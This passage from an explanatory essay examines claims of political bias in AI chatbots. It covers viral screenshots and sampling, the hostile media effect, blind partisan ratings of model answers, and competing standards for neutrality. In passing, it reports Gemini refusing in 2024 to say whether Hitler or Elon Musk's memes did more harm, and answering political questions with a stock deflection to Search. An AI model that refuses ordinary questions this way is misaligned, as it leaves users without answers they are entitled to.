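A viral example is also poor evidence about which of two chatbots is more biased. Suppose one chatbot gives a slanted answer to 1 in 100 test questions and another to 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 people ask each chatbot one question. The first produces about 1,000 slanted answers and the second about ten. The chance that the second produces none is about 1 in 20,000, so critics will almost certainly find a damning screenshot of both. But if someone announces a single test in advance and reports whatever happens, the first chatbot is 100 times as likely as the second to give a slanted answer. A screenshot can therefore be strong or nearly worthless evidence, depending on how many unreported attempts came before it.

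### Why posts about the other side spread

The best-known evidence on what partisans share comes from Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden's *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). They analyzed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted words that referred to liberals or conservatives, such as politicians' names or "far-right", and words that expressed emotion. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional word of these kinds, controlling for factors such as the account's follower count and whether the post had a picture or a link.

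Each word about the opposing side was associated with about 67 percent more shares overall, 41 percent more for news outlets and 99 percent more for members of Congress. Words about the poster's own side had no significant effect overall, and moral-emotional words were associated with about 10 percent more shares. Rathje and colleagues found no significant difference between liberal and conservative accounts, so outrage about the other side seems to attract shares equally well for both, as it would need to in order to explain complaints of bias from both sides.

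Their method counts every mention of an opponent, so a neutral reference counts the same as an insult. The Facebook reactions suggest that hostility was common, since words about the other side strongly predicted "angry" reactions, while words about the poster's own side predicted "love". The results are also correlational, and politicians may mention their opponents most when there is big news, which people would share anyway.

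*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring hostility itself. The researchers had GPT-4o label 62,118 Facebook posts from 484 partisan American accounts in July 2024. In the week before the attempted assassination of Trump, hostile posts drew 43 percent more engagement than other posts on conservative accounts and about 46 percent more on liberal ones. After the shooting, conservative accounts' posts expressing solidarity with their own side drew 53 percent more engagement, compared with 20 percent more for hostile posts. After Biden left the race, the corresponding figures for liberal accounts were 91 and 79 percent.

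The pattern also appears outside the United States, though with smaller effects. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2021 analysis on posts by pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources in Ukraine. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, words about the other side were the strongest predictor of engagement in three of the four datasets, and each such word added between 4 and 23 percent to engagement. After the invasion, solidarity with Ukraine became the strongest predictor.

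By contrast, *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that Twitter posts mentioning the opposing side received fewer likes than posts mentioning the poster's own side, although the difference was not significant in Canada. It counted likes ten minutes after a post appeared, whereas Rathje and colleagues counted shares. The findings could both be true if people like posts that praise their own side and share posts that condemn the other.

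None of this research looked at chatbot screenshots. A screenshot becomes a post about opponents when the caption blames them for the chatbot's answer, as when Raichik wrote of "Woke ChatGPT". It seems reasonable to expect such posts to spread like other posts about opponents, but that is an extrapolation. One side may also post more of them, even if both sides' posts spread equally well. Marks and colleagues found hostility in 24 percent of conservative accounts' posts and 5 percent of liberal accounts' posts. If accounts treat chatbots the same way, people would see more complaints of left-wing bias than of right-wing bias, whatever the chatbots wrote.

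### Viral answers and ordinary ones

No study appears to have compared viral political screenshots with a random sample of the same chatbot's answers. Such a comparison would show directly how much the screenshots differ from what users normally get. The closest evidence comes from collections of shared conversations.

People who share AI conversations don't always pick the worst answers. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations that users had made public through links, over 70 percent of them from ChatGPT, and warns that these users probably chose exchanges they considered appropriate or valuable. *Trust No Bot* (2024) compared two older collections and found much higher rates of explanations, fact-finding and computer code in the conversations users had picked out to share than in the logged ones. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used screenshots of companion chatbots from Reddit, where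 users favored sensational exchanges, and cautions that extreme ones are overrepresented. People select different exchanges depending on why they share them, and political screenshots probably resemble the Reddit collection more.

Grok offers a better opportunity, because X users can bring it into a public thread and anyone can read its reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from the feature's first three months, March to May 2025. Politics was a topic in 38 percent of them. The median reply received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or responses. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million posts involving Grok and also found that users often asked it to settle political disputes. Its replies got far fewer likes and responses than people's posts did.

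Very few Grok answers therefore reach a million people. It is not known whether those that do also differ from typical replies in political slant, because Bobek and colleagues did not score the replies for it. With a sample like theirs, a researcher could score a random set of Grok's replies and the most widely shared ones by the same method and compare the results.

### What one example can prove

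Critics can reasonably defend relying on single examples, because some complaints don't depend on how often a problem occurs, and one answer can be enough to expose a fault that affects everyone.

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that its image generator seemed unable to portray white people, particularly in historical scenes. Google took the feature offline and apologized. The Washington Examiner's *Google's AI bot accused of left-wing bias* quoted Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google vice president, who conceded that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Even without knowing what share of Gemini's images had this fault, the fact that simple requests kept producing the same kind of error suggests a common cause, such as an instruction or a goal in training, rather than bad luck. An example that exposes a deliberate rule is also informative, because the rule applies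 to all of the product's users. The images alone could not show whether Google had intended the result.

Complaints about Gemini's text answers in the same weeks varied in strength. Peter Hasson, an editor at Fox News, showed in a post that Gemini had invented negative reviews of his book about left-wing bias at Google. Gemini attributed one of them to the Washington Free Beacon, whose actual review was positive. This case proves that Gemini could fabricate damaging material about a real author, but not that it did so more often to conservatives, because Hasson's post did not include the same request about a liberal author's book.

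One genuine answer can generally show that a chatbot is capable of something. It takes more than one to show that the chatbot usually does it, or does it more to one side, because those are claims about frequency.

### What makes an example informative

A reader who sees a shocking answer needs to rule out several innocent or partial explanations for it, and the person who posts it can help by publishing more than the screenshot.

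The full transcript shows whether the user asked the chatbot to play a character, pressed it repeatedly or revealed a political identity first. It should come with any custom instructions, any saved memories, the date and the model's name. The date matters because companies change their products in response to complaints. Soon after the Gemini episode, the chatbot answered many questions about conservative figures and controversial subjects only with a stock reply suggesting Google Search. Anyone who tried to reproduce the earlier answers then would have failed, even if the original screenshots were accurate.

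Repeating a prompt, each time in a new conversation, shows whether a chatbot's slanted answer is typical, but ruling out such answers takes many runs. A model that gives a slanted answer one time in 20 has a 21 percent chance of not giving it in 30 runs. A company that tries a prompt a few times and can't reproduce the answer has shown only that the answer isn't typical.

A mirrored prompt makes the same request about the other side. Cruz's comparison is a poor example, since a sitting American senator and a dead Cuban dictator differ in much more than their politics. Raichik's pairing of two American media figures is better, but a single pair can still mislead. A completely even-handed chatbot might refuse half of all requests for praise at random. If 100 people each asked it to praise one conservative and one liberal, about 25 would see it refuse the conservative and praise the liberal,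 and another 25 would see the opposite. Each side would then have about 25 genuine screenshots that seem to show bias against it. If someone made each request ten times, the chance that this chatbot would refuse the conservative every time and praise the liberal every time would be about one in a million.

This worry was realistic in 2023, when users reported that similar prompts could produce completely different responses. It applies less to recent commercial models, whose political answers rarely switch sides when someone repeats a prompt.

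The denominator is the total number of attempts made to get the examples. Three screenshots of slanted answers could come from five attempts or from 5,000. The MRC's photo ID test handled this better than most viral posts because it reported every chatbot's answer, not just ChatGPT's. The denominator must also fit the claim. A complaint about how ChatGPT treats conservative politicians should be measured against the number of comparable requests about politicians, not all three billion daily messages, which include recipes and homework.

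## Why partisans judge the same answer differently

A conservative and a progressive can read the same chatbot answer and each conclude that it favors the other side. Psychologists documented this hostile media effect with television news decades before chatbots. Because of it, even a full transcript, repeated runs and a mirrored prompt would not settle every argument about an answer.

### Thirty-six minutes of television news

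In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. Over the following weeks, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it (*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, 1985). Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. They all watched the same six segments, mostly in small groups with students who held different views, and then filled in a questionnaire.

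| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programs favored the other, and each side guessed that the editors personally held views opposed to its own.

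Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. One is that opponents judge fairness by different standards. People tend to accept evidence that suits them and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't, so they come to believe that most of the good evidence is on their side. A program that gives both sides equal weight then seems to them to have left a lot out. Two opponents could agree on exactly what a program contained and still both call it unfair.

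The other mechanism is a difference in perception, in which opponents disagree about the content itself. For example, students on opposing sides gave different estimates of the favorable and unfavorable references, though they had all heard the same ones. Later researchers usually divide this mechanism into selective recall (remembering the hostile passages better) and different categorization (counting a passage as hostile when an opponent counts it as neutral or friendly). Researchers could not separate the two with the 1985 questionnaire.

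Vallone and colleagues tested whether perception alone explained the gap in perceived bias by comparing the two sides again while statistically controlling for what each student thought the programs had contained. The gap remained, so standards and perception both contributed. In the distance model, critics with different standards measure from different reference points, and critics with different perceptions also disagree about where the answer is.

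Suppose a chatbot gives two arguments for requiring photo ID at the polls, two against, and a sentence about how popular ID laws are. A conservative who thinks the case for ID is overwhelming may object to the equal treatment. A progressive may count the sentence about popularity as a third argument in favor. Both would be complaining about the same answer, but the conservative would be applying a different standard, while the progressive would be classifying a sentence differently.

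Within both partisan groups, the students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict highest saw the most bias against their side, so ignorance does not explain the effect. Those students also tended to care more about the conflict, and Vallone and colleagues could not fully separate the influence of knowledge from that of concern. Either way, the effect is probably strongest in the people most likely to write to an editor or post a chatbot's answer with an angry caption.

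The experiment did not establish whether the coverage was balanced. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of the footage and left that question to others. On every measure, the neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli students than to the pro-Arab ones, which might suggest that the coverage was biased against Israel. But the neutral students who knew as much as a typical partisan gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

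Partisans do not always see coverage as biased against their side. In a telephone survey just before the 1980 presidential election, 66 percent of 160 registered voters considered the media fair. Among the voters who saw favoritism, 89 percent thought it worked against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see bias against their own candidate. Few of those participants still felt strongly about either man.

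### How large the effect is

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer (2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average gap between opposing sides of 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve, two people picked at random, one from each side, will differ in the predicted direction about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The statistics in the 1985 paper, the best-known demonstration of the effect, imply an unusually large gap of about 2.3 standard deviations.

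An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) found a correlation of 0.296 across 34 studies, which converts to a gap of about 0.62. Krismer criticized its statistical methods and its mixing of experiments with surveys about "the media" in general, where researchers can't tell what coverage respondents have in mind. Krismer counted only experiments in which both sides judged the same material and could call it biased in either direction. The two analyses still found gaps of nearly the same size, and Krismer's tests found no sign that journals had published only the successful experiments.

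Krismer also separates two versions of the effect. In the *absolute* version, the coverage is neutral and each side says it favors the other. In the *relative* version, the coverage does lean, both sides notice which way, and the side it leans against sees a bigger lean. Only the absolute version produces opposite complaints about a chatbot, because in the relative version progressives and conservatives would both say that a left-leaning answer leans left and disagree only about how much.

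It is unclear whether partisans will read a chatbot's answer as hostile or favorable, partly because the size of its audience can vary so much. Krismer describes a proposal by Gunther and Schmitt (2004) that people perceive hostility in mass media because the audience is large, and read similar material more favorably when few others will see it. A reply in a private chat has one reader, but a screenshot of it may reach a million. If Gunther and Schmitt are right, the same answer might seem acceptable in someone's own chat and biased in a feed. None of the experiments described here tested this.

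### Text written by AI

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) asked whether changing the text would change partisans' judgments. If it would, readers are reacting at least partly to the text, not just projecting their own politics onto it.

In the first experiment, 179 American Republicans saw ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Conservatives in a pilot test had picked these as the least trustworthy of twenty. Each participant saw some of the headlines in their original form and some after a language model had replaced the emotive words with milder ones. The milder wording did not change how trustworthy or complete participants found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the view behind them. In a second experiment, the model also changed how each headline framed its issue. Conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures, and liberals did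 not react against the new versions.

The study used news headlines, and the participants were not aware of any chatbot's opinion, so the results apply to chatbot answers only by analogy. They suggest that softening a model's wording without changing its argument will not win over people who object to the argument. Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models play the part of the participants, and all six wrongly predicted that the milder wording would work.

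Readers can also recognize a real political lean in a chatbot, even though partisanship affects what they see. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with bots designed to lean left or right. Most participants correctly identified their bot's leaning, and they felt politically closer to it when it matched their own.

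### What 10,007 Americans saw in chatbot answers

The largest direct test is a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge the replies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each, without being told which model had written what. Respondents compared two answers and said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction, Grimmer told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

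On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Fox Business reports that respondents rated OpenAI's o3 as leaning left on 27 topics and unslanted on the other three. But they rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six topics, right on three and unslanted on 21.

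Partisan perception alone can't produce this pattern. If the answers had been neutral and each side had seen them as hostile to its views, Democrats would have called them right-wing. Respondents may have already heard that AI is "woke" and answered accordingly, but they did not know which company's model they were judging, so that belief would have affected o3 and Gemini alike. The difference between those two has to come from the text of the answers.

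Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. When the three researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant. Democrats and independents saw less, though Democrats still saw it in three of the five major models. Both parties agreed on the direction of the slant but not on its size, which looks like the relative version of the hostile media effect.

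The progressive complaint is therefore harder to explain than the conservative one. An average Democrat who compared these answers without knowing their source would not have concluded that ChatGPT was right-wing. Some progressives may have seen one of the exceptions, such as the answer on the death penalty from Amazon's Nova, which respondents rated as fairly right-slanted. Activists may also be well to the left of the average Democrat in the survey, and so have a different reference point. And QuitGPT objects mostly to OpenAI's politics and contracts, which ratings of answers don't measure.

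The ratings are a limited measure of lean. Respondents judged the answers by their own standards, so a shared verdict of "left" means that the answers were to the left of what most of these Americans considered neutral in 2025, not that the answers were wrong. Companies have since replaced most of the models involved.

### Asking for neutrality

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral and had people judge the new answers. Harrison gives the death penalty as an example. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba had answered that the United States should abolish it because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this answer as left-leaning. Under the neutral instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided.

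Respondents found the neutral answers less slanted, higher in quality and more trustworthy. According to Polarization Research Lab, perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had seen the most slant to begin with.

The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", but Feroz and Kunst's failed experiment with milder words is a reason to doubt that this vocabulary changed how readers judged the answers. The Google answer also included arguments that the Alibaba one left out. A proper test would add the careful words and the arguments separately, in different answers.

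Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality scores to answers they perceived as unslanted. In the later round of ratings, though, each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did. People may also prefer a slanted chatbot when they choose one in advance. In the experiments with openly partisan bots, 88.8 percent of liberals selected the left-leaning bot and 64.2 percent of conservatives selected the right-leaning one.

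Hall cautions against taking this too far, because the questions mostly concerned values. People can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it. On factual questions, Hall told Harrison, the correct answer may differ from the one people perceive as neutral. Even an "I'll just tell you facts" tone might come across as bias. Hall's essay gives an example of the opposite failure, putting apparent neutrality ahead of a correct answer. In February 2024, Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm.

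Senator Markey argued that Republicans mistake fact-based answers for hostility to conservatives. The survey is evidence against this as a general explanation, because Democrats also saw a left-wing lean on questions where the facts were not the main issue. His explanation could still hold for subjects such as climate change or the result of the 2020 election, where a model that hedges to please everyone would misinform some people. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall planned to study questions with clear factual answers next.

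### How a claim about bias becomes a belief

People in the survey of anonymous answers saw only the text. Outside a survey, they know the product's name and have usually heard something about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how such prior information affects people. In their experiment, a warning that ChatGPT was biased against a participant's party made it up to 28 percent less persuasive. The details of the experiment show how little it takes to give two groups opposite beliefs about the same system.

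The three-round conversations with GPT-4.1 took place in December 2025 and early January 2026. Beforehand, some Republicans read that the model's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academia and progressive websites, while some Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

The stronger warning also described Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized the Democratic Party. All of this was true, and the photographs of him with Trump and Pelosi were genuine. DiGiuseppe and Robison portrayed the same person as an ally of either party by choosing which facts to mention.

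Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which fits both the earlier ratings and two years of public complaints about "woke" AI. The warnings made members of both parties more likely to say this, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Many Democrats therefore came to believe that ChatGPT had a right-wing bias after reading a one-paragraph warning and chatting briefly with it about economics.

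The belief made the model's arguments less persuasive. Among participants who saw no warning, 34.4 percent gave up their mistaken economic view entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger warning. The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. The warning reduced persuasion because it said the bias ran against the participant's own side. A separate group, which read only that AI systems in general can be biased, with no direction given, was persuaded about as much as people who had read nothing.

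Strong partisans reacted no more than weak ones, and people who intensely distrusted the other party reacted no more than those who didn't. This differs from the hostile media experiments that found a larger effect in people who cared more about the issue. Perhaps people need little prior commitment to react when they are told directly that a source is against them.

Political leaders make such statements to their supporters all the time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Trump's order against "woke AI" and Democrats' growing concern that technology companies are aligning with the Trump administration. Republicans who follow the news will mostly hear that chatbots reflect the politics of Silicon Valley progressives, while Democrats will mostly hear about donations to Trump and government contracts. Both then open ChatGPT expecting it to oppose them,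 and they read an ambiguous sentence or an unwelcome fact as confirmation. This can happen even when they see the same answer and everything they have heard is true.

Part of that account is an extrapolation. The warnings in the experiment came from researchers in a survey, and a politician's warning might convince supporters more and everyone else less. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about ChatGPT's bias only once, right after a conversation in which it had been told to change the participant's mind, and they did not test how people read its later answers. We don't know how long the belief lasts. It did have room to grow, though, because most participants who saw no warning did not have strong opinions about the political bias of models.

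### When both sides complain

People whose work draws complaints from both left and right often take this as a sign that their work is roughly balanced. The hostile media effect seems to support them, since even fair coverage can draw complaints from both sides. Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* describes reporters on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict who receive a deluge of complaints however fairly they try to cover it.

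Critics on both sides can object to an answer that leans one way, so complaints from both don't show that it is neutral. In the distance model, the two critics have reference points at −0.5 and +0.5, and each tolerates a distance of 0.3. An answer at −0.1 is left of the midpoint, but both critics complain because it is 0.4 from one reference point and 0.6 from the other.

They also both complain about every other answer between −0.2 and +0.2. In general, if the progressive's reference point is *r*ₚ, the conservative's is *r*꜀ and both have tolerance *t*, both complain whenever the answer *x* satisfies

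*r*ₚ + *t* < *x* < *r*꜀ − *t*

The further apart two critics are, the wider the range of answers they both complain about, and the less informative their complaints are. If their reference points are −1 and +1, both would complain about any answer between −0.7 and +0.7, including answers that most people would call plainly partisan.

Biased perception widens the range again. Suppose each critic sees the answer as shifted by an amount *h* toward the other side. The range in which both complain grows by *h* at each end:

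*r*ₚ + *t* − *h* < *x* < *r*꜀ − *t* + *h*

With the original reference points and *h* = 0.2, the range of answers that anger both sides runs from −0.4 to +0.4. An answer at −0.35 is only 0.15 from the progressive's neutral point, but the progressive reads it as −0.15, which is 0.35 away, and complains that it is right-wing. The hostile media effect therefore weakens the inference it seemed to support, because the more strongly partisans misperceive an answer, the more lopsided it can be and still anger both sides.

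Complaints are also a poor sample of opinion. Vallone and colleagues pointed out that partisans who are satisfied with coverage, or pleased that it favors them, rarely write in to say so. Some who do complain may not believe the coverage is biased, and may instead be pressing for better treatment next time. Organized campaigns on both sides are enough to produce accusations of left-wing and right-wing bias against almost any product, regardless of how its answers lean.

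Vallone and colleagues also warned that the media "presumably are sometimes guilty as charged". Similarly, a company can't dismiss its critics' complaints as biased perception just because the critics are partisan. Checking whether the complaints are right requires evidence that doesn't depend on who chose to complain, such as ratings from randomly sampled members of both parties who don't know which product they are judging.

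Harrison reports that when Americans rated AI models' answers in 2025 without knowing where they came from, they perceived a stronger left-wing slant in OpenAI's models than in any other company's, about four times that of Google's. OpenAI also draws complaints from both sides, but these ratings don't support the usual inference that such complaints mean its models are near the middle.

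## What a neutral answer is measured against

Critics who agree about what an answer contains may still measure its lean from different reference points. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and a chatbot replies:

> Supporters of the death penalty argue that some murderers deserve death and that executions deter others. Opponents argue that courts sometimes convict innocent people and that the state should not kill as a punishment. The choice depends on how you weigh these arguments.

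People who argue about political bias judge neutrality against at least six reference points: the midpoint between the parties, majority opinion, expert consensus, equal space for each side, equal treatment of requests that differ only in which side they favor, and refusal to take a position. The same answer can be judged left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, depending on which reference point a critic uses.

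### Two polls, two centers

The midpoint between the parties is halfway between the positions of a typical Democrat and a typical Republican. Researchers use something close to it when they compare a model's answers with those of each party's supporters, as Törnberg and Schimmel did. This standard is appealing because neither party alone defines what is neutral.

*Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults in July. Republicans and Republican leaners favored the death penalty by 84 percent to 15, while Democrats and Democratic leaners split 51 to 48. If the four options are numbered from 1 (strongly favor) to 4 (strongly oppose), the average Republican is at 1.7 and the average Democrat at 2.5, so the midpoint between them is 2.1, close to "somewhat favor". The chatbot's answer takes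 neither side, which puts it at 2.5, the same as the average Democrat, so it leans left when measured against that midpoint.

In an October Gallup poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats favored the death penalty (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). This gives a different midpoint, 50.5 percent, and an answer that takes neither side is neutral by that measure.

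A neutral answer can also be measured against majority opinion. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* did this when it noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro argued against the death penalty although, by Gallup's count, most Americans had supported it for decades. The democratic argument for this standard is that a product everyone uses shouldn't treat the most common view as a fringe one. But polls disagree about whether a majority supports the death penalty. Pew found 66 percent in favor and 32 percent opposed, while Gallup found 49 percent in favor and 45 percent opposed, the first time its measure of support had fallen below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*).

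Much of the difference comes from how the pollsters ask. Pew ran telephone and online surveys side by side in 2019 and 2020 and found support for the death penalty 9 to 13 points higher online. Gallup's long-running series uses telephone interviews, while Pew's current figure comes from a mostly online panel. This explains only part of the present 17-point gap. Tennessee's failed attempt to execute Christa Pike, the day before Gallup started interviewing, may also have lowered support, although YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans oppose livestreaming executions* (2026) found more supporters than opponents in the same month. Wording matters too, since 68 percent in Pew's survey said the death penalty was morally justified for a crime like murder, while 52 percent found it morally acceptable in a Gallup poll described in the Death Penalty Information Center's *New poll shows more Americans view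 the death penalty as morally unacceptable* (2026).

A developer who wanted the default to follow the majority would have to choose a pollster, a question and a date. Gallup had put support for the death penalty at 52 percent a year earlier, and Catholic Standard's *Poll: Support for death penalty dips to minority* (2026) reports that Gallup considered the two results statistically similar. A model that followed Gallup's majority would no longer have had a majority position to follow, because of a change that may be due to chance.

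The midpoint between the parties can also move. If the parties are at −0.5 and +0.5 on the left-right line and the left-wing party moves to −0.9, the midpoint moves from 0 to −0.2, and a chatbot answer that stays at 0 now counts as slightly right-wing. A party can therefore shift the definition of neutral toward itself by becoming more extreme. Some moral traditions also fit poorly on a line between the two parties. The Catholic Church opposes both capital punishment, which puts it near Democrats, and abortion, which puts it near Republicans.

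### What experts can settle

Expert consensus is the view that most specialists in a field hold. DiGiuseppe and Robison relied on it when they took the correct answers to their economic questions from academic economists, as did Senator Markey when he defended "fact-based" results. Its main advantage is that specialists have examined evidence that most voters and politicians have not.

For the death penalty, that evidence bears on only part of the question, because no study can establish whether a murderer deserves to die. On deterrence, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the homicide rate. The invented answer lists deterrence as an argument without mentioning this, so someone who measures it against the research could say it is too favorable to supporters and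 leans right.

Sticking to factual questions wouldn't end the argument either. In the Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats were 33 points apart on whether they favored the death penalty. They were 54 points apart on whether Black and white people are equally likely to receive it for similar crimes, with 77 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats saying they are. An answer that only summarized research on sentencing could therefore seem more partisan than one that took a position on the death penalty.

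### Judging the form of an answer

The other reference points don't require the developer to decide which position is correct. One is equal space, which means giving each side's arguments the same room so that readers see both cases. The Washington Post used a version of this standard when it counted how often chatbots presented only one side.

Someone still has to decide how many sides there are and which questions have more than one. The invented answer leaves out the possibility that a state keeps the death penalty in law but halts executions, as Tennessee did after the failed attempt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers in the Post's test. According to The Decoder, it was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Giving both sides equal space requires such an argument, but many people would consider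 it a fault to include one.

Equal treatment of mirrored requests means giving people on opposing sides the same quality of help. A tester might ask for one essay arguing for keeping the death penalty and another for abolishing it, then compare their quality. Treatment audits rely on this comparison, which doesn't require anyone to agree on where the political center is. However, a chatbot could write two equally persuasive essays and still tell everyone who asks directly that the country should abolish the death penalty.

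A chatbot can also decline to take a position. Swissinfo quoted Joshua Yang, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, as saying that ChatGPT described itself as neutral and gave no answer when asked whether to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Before the 2024 European elections, *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (Haman and Školník, 2024) found that Gemini mostly refused political questions, while ChatGPT rated the parties. The argument for declining is that the decision belongs to the voter, but a refusal can withhold facts the voter needs, such as how often courts have overturned death sentences.

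A chatbot can also avoid a verdict and still favor one side. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reported that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reported that when researchers at the Open University of Catalonia ran more than 1,200 queries about Spanish politics, the chatbots on every platform recommended the center-left PSOE most often. The conservative Partido Popular appeared in the most responses, but the chatbots explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30 percent of cases.

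The table compares the invented answer with each reference point. It also adds the practice of countries that have abolished the death penalty. Justin Mazzola of Amnesty International USA put the number of these countries at 113 in Miller's article.

| Reference point | What it implies here | The invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties, online survey | Mild support | Leans left |
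| Midpoint between the parties, telephone poll | An even split | Neutral |
| Majority opinion, online survey | 66% in favor | Leans left |
| Majority opinion, telephone poll | 49% in favor, 45% opposed | Close to neutral |
| Research on deterrence | No established effect | Leans right |
| Equal space | Two arguments for each side | Neutral |
| Mirrored requests | Equally good help for both sides | A single answer can't show this |
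| Declining to take a position | No verdict | Neutral |
| Countries that have abolished it | Abolition | Leans right |

### When one side is wrong about the facts

Equal space is much harder to defend when the user asks whether human activity is warming the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for the world's governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. An accurate answer has to give that conclusion more space than the case against it, because three paragraphs on each side would falsely suggest that scientists are evenly divided.

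The chatbot can avoid part of the conflict by separating the factual question from the political one. It can say plainly that humans are warming the climate, then give several sides of the argument about a carbon tax. This works less well for topics like deterrence, where the evidence is inconclusive and partisans have already taken sides.

Some people conclude that accuracy itself makes a chatbot lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this idea on small models. The researchers trained *reward models*, which score possible replies while developers are training a chatbot, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of mostly apolitical facts and removed the little political content they found. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning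 statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training material, and the gap usually grew with model size.

The results for individual topics make it hard to attribute the left lean to accuracy. If accuracy caused it, the lean should be largest where one side disputes established facts. Adding the study's overall effect to its effect for each topic gives left-leaning statements an advantage of 0.07 points on climate change but 0.23 on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs, so differences in how it phrased the two sides may also have contributed. Fulay and colleagues found that simple word patterns could not explain most of the lean, and left its cause open.

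In a later experiment in *Nature*, which XYZ also describes, models argued for political candidates in three countries. The models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims. Similar requests therefore got replies that were not equally true, which is a problem for anyone who wants both equal treatment and accuracy. Correcting the false claims could leave the right-wing candidates with fewer arguments, but leaving them in would give those candidates' supporters worse information. The experiment can't show whether right-wing positions need more false claims to defend them, because the models may have copied weak arguments from their training text.

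A rule that applies equally to everyone can also affect the parties unequally. *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of the pro-Trump users than of the pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. A policy that ignored party would therefore still have suspended more Trump supporters, so the unequal numbers alone don't show that Twitter discriminated.

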